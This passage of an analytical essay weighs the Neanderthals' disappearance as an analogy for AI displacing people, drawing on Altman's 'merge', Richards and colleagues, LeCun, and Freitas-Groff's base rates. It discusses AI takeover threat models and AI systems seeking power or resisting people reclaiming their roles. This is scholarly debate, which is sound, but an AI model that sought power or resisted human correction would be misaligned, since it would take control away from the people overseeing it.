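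If competition removed the Neanderthals, their case supports the comparison, because it would show that an advantage too small for anyone to notice can end a human population. The strength of that support depends on the kind of advantage. In the model by Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, a small group with a richer culture can replace a much larger population, and AI systems also began as a small and unusually productive group. If the advantage was instead in surviving cold winters, for instance because of warmer clothes, the case would have little relevance to AI.

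If the Neanderthals died out because there were too few of them, most of the comparison with AI no longer applies. Inbreeding, a shortage of partners and a run of bad luck threaten populations of hundreds or thousands. A slight but lasting shortage of births could affect a population of any size, so that part of the research is more relevant to people today. AI would still have to cause the shortage, and people would have centuries to notice it.

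One feature of Kolodny and Feldman's neutral drift model carries over to AI, even though the model assumes that neither side is better and the argument about AI assumes that AI is. Replacement happens in the model because migration goes only one way. Roles could also pass only from people to AI if firms that delegate work can't easily take it back. Suppose 5 per cent of the roles that people still hold pass to AI every year and none return. The human share then halves about every 14 years, even if AI is no better than people at any of the work. If people also regain 1 per cent of AI's roles each year, their share settles at about 17 per cent instead of falling to zero. The rate at which work returns to people may therefore matter as much to a forecast of displacement as the size of AI's advantage.

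If humans displaced the Neanderthals through violence, the case would support fears of an AI takeover, but it would not support the argument that people could be displaced without one. In response to a question the website Edge asked in 2015, one contributor named "violent suppression" as one way for power to change hands, and added that this was presumably what humans did to the Neanderthals. There is little physical evidence for this.

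### Absorption and the merge

If interbreeding absorbed the Neanderthals, the nearest parallel is a future in which people and AI combine. Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* calls this "probably our best-case scenario". His reasoning resembles competitive exclusion. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he would rather have everyone on one team. Otherwise, he guesses, humans could serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) He expects merging to be gradual and thinks it has already begun, with phones and social media that steer what people do and feel.

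Altman's examples of merging range from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending an AI doesn't sound like a true merge, and it puts "survive" in quotation marks when describing Altman's plan. Altman also has a commercial interest in the idea. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his company for connecting brains to computers.

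The parallel between interbreeding and merging with AI is also loose. A child of a Neanderthal and a *Homo sapiens* got half its genes from each parent and could pass on some of both. Nobody inherits a brain implant, so each generation would have to merge with AI again, and the company selling the implants could change the terms or withdraw the product.

A merged mind could become less and less human as its artificial part improved. If a brain and its implant each did half of a person's thinking at first, and the implant's capacity doubled every year while the brain's stayed the same, the brain would contribute about 0.1 per cent after ten years. That is less than the roughly 2 per cent of many people's DNA that comes from Neanderthals. Thinking doesn't divide up as neatly as DNA, and a small human part might still set the goals for the rest. But the brain and the implant can compete for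 the same decisions, so merging doesn't by itself stop the human share from shrinking.

Whether absorption would count as survival depends on what people want to preserve, so people who agree on what will happen may still disagree about what would be lost. Those who care about human bodies and minds as they are now would say that humans had disappeared, as the Neanderthals did even though some of their genes survived. Altman writes that we'll be the first species to design our own descendants. Someone who shares this view might see even machines with no human part as heirs. The contributor to Edge similarly asked whether it would be so bad for humans to end up as the species that gave birth to intelligence, given how greedy and irrational they are.

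### The objection that AI doesn't compete with us

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reject any comparison between AI and a species that drives another extinct. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, they argue that one species causes another's extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, or changing its environment. They think none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its energy, materials and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control how much it affects the climate. They conclude that a superintelligent system would presumably want to preserve humanity, since people are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours.

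Richards and colleagues are right that AI's dependence on people makes the two cases very different, and this is a strong objection to the idea that today's AI could push people aside as *Homo sapiens* may have pushed aside the Neanderthals. They also accept that their conclusion might change if every step from mining to chip-making were automated, because an AI might then no longer need people. They expect that to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each step.

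AI can still compete with people even though people supply it. Farmers provide all of their cattle's feed, yet cattle take up grain and land that could feed people. Similarly, somebody chooses to sell a data centre its electricity, but nobody else can then use that electricity. As in the displacement argument, the competition is between people who own or use AI and people who don't.

The comparison with plants is also less comforting than it sounds, because people can't live without plants but have still cleared enormous areas of forest and kept the crops they want. If an AI economy needed a million engineers and miners, that would be a reason to look after them and their suppliers, but not the other eight billion people. The checkpoints are uncertain too, because at each one someone would have to give up the benefits of further automation while competitors might not.

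Richards and colleagues give another example that helps the argument for displacement without a plan. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, they cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example supports their point well, but it also shows that organisms without intelligence or intentions can destroy others by changing the environment. Their essay is about a rogue superintelligence, so they had no need to consider this implication.

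### The objection that AI has no wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI never had to evolve and so didn't develop the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. According to Boudry and Friederich, optimists think this difference makes the comparison between species fail. On this view, people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one they made themselves.

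LeCun has since added that even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a desire for power. Orangutans are clever but solitary and don't try to dominate one another, while wolves and baboons do. He expects AI systems to resemble a politician's staff who are smarter than their boss. Such staff advise the politician, who makes the decisions, and most of them don't want to take over.

His objection applies to Ngo's version of the second-species argument, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with ours. Critics reply that developers don't know how to guarantee such obedience, and that a system could seek power as a means to some other goal even if nobody gave it a drive to dominate. This dispute matters a great deal for the risk of an AI takeover.

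A desire to dominate matters much less for competitive displacement. At the appliance maker, the managers would still have lost their jobs to a perfectly obedient advertising system. The politician in LeCun's example could also come to approve every recommendation from his staff because his own judgment is slower and worse. He would still formally decide, but replacing him would change very little. If competition for food removed the Neanderthals, they are another example, since no *Homo sapiens* needed to want dominance over them or even know that they were dying out.

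LeCun's objection still counts against the most pessimistic versions of the argument. AI systems with no interest in power wouldn't resist if people decided to take their roles back, whereas *Homo sapiens* would presumably have defended its hunting grounds. Displacement by such systems would therefore be easier to reverse than displacement by rivals. Whether people could reverse it would then depend on other people, such as the owners who profit from AI, and on whether anyone still had the skills to do the work.

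### What one chosen case can tell us

Even if competition removed the Neanderthals and none of the differences from AI mattered, they would be only one case, and one case adds little evidence when it has several possible explanations. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that capable newcomers usually eliminate the residents and that they rarely do. Suppose also that the Neanderthals had a 95 per cent chance of disappearing if newcomers usually eliminate residents, and a 50 per cent chance if they rarely do, because a small population might have died out anyway. Learning that the Neanderthals disappeared would then raise the probability that newcomers usually eliminate residents from 50 to about 66 per cent.

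That calculation assumes that someone picked the case without knowing how it ended, but writers on AI chose the Neanderthals because they disappeared. Anyone who searches the history of life for a population that vanished after a more capable one arrived will find an example, whether this happens nearly always or once in a thousand times. Finding one therefore shows that such a disappearance is possible, but leaves its probability at 50 per cent.

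The obvious remedy is to look at more cases. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful species mostly cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The monkeys in turn help the wolves find rodents. According to the essay, disasters make up a small share of all such relationships, and there is no reason why AI should be different.

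The essay acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species. But its reassuring total includes many species, such as plankton, that have never needed anything humans wanted, and these are little evidence of what happens when two populations depend on the same land. The essay's reason for expecting the pattern to continue is even weaker. It argues that greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as elimination, so the mix of outcomes should stay the same. But in the best-documented case, extinctions increased as humans became far more capable, and species now go extinct 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the normal background rate, according to figures in Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

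### Base rates from other species

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify outcomes in a wider *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely each outcome is. One of his classes covers contact between animals and a newly capable species. He included invasive mammals as well as humans, because these mammals bring abilities that the local animals have never faced.

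His extinction rate varies by a factor of about 450 depending on which species he counts. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant newcomers. But there are eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaged over all eight, the rate is 6.25 per cent, and averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11 per cent. Averaging over more species would make sense if AI were as likely to resemble a gorilla or a lemur as a human. People who worry about AI expect it to be at least as capable as a human, and for them 50 per cent is closer to the right figure.

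Other choices lower the rate. Megafauna were unusually vulnerable because they bred slowly and made attractive prey. Among birds on islands, each additional mammal predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while additional mammal herbivores had no measurable effect, so what the newcomer did to the birds mattered more than its being new. Freitas-Groff also observes that the class as a whole is some evidence against competitive exclusion, since so many species have survived the arrival of capable newcomers.

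He estimated the share of species that a newly capable species eliminates in the equivalent of 50 years, adjusting for how much faster AI might act than humans did. The weighted average was 6.7 per cent by ordinary averaging but 0.5 per cent by a method that gives less influence to the highest figures. He then combined this class with others, such as past inventions and known threats to human survival. His starting estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the share of human resources that AI would come to control, they run from 5 to 60 per cent.

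Freitas-Groff describes his estimates as rough and not definitive. The gap between his two sets of estimates is more informative than either set, because the share of resources he expects AI to control is much larger than his estimated chance of extinction. Humans have similarly taken much of the land that wild animals once used, but most of those species still exist, often in much smaller numbers. A wider reference class that includes these species therefore supports relative displacement and some absolute losses more than it supports extinction.

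The outcomes are much worse in the class closest to the Neanderthals. All the other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia have disappeared, including the Denisovans, close relatives of the Neanderthals who are known mostly from their DNA. These humans probably needed much the same things as *Homo sapiens*, so they are better evidence about competitors than plankton or bees. But there were only a handful of them, interbreeding absorbed at least some Denisovans, and nobody knows how many would have died out anyway. Counting every other species in the genus *Homo* would make the rate of elimination misleadingly low, because many died out before *Homo sapiens* could have met them. If there were about 18 such species and *Homo sapiens* eliminated only the Neanderthals, the rate would be under 6 per cent.

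Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's examples with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by choosing cases of contact based on how much the two populations needed the same resources and whether the newcomer needed the resident, and only then checking which residents survived.
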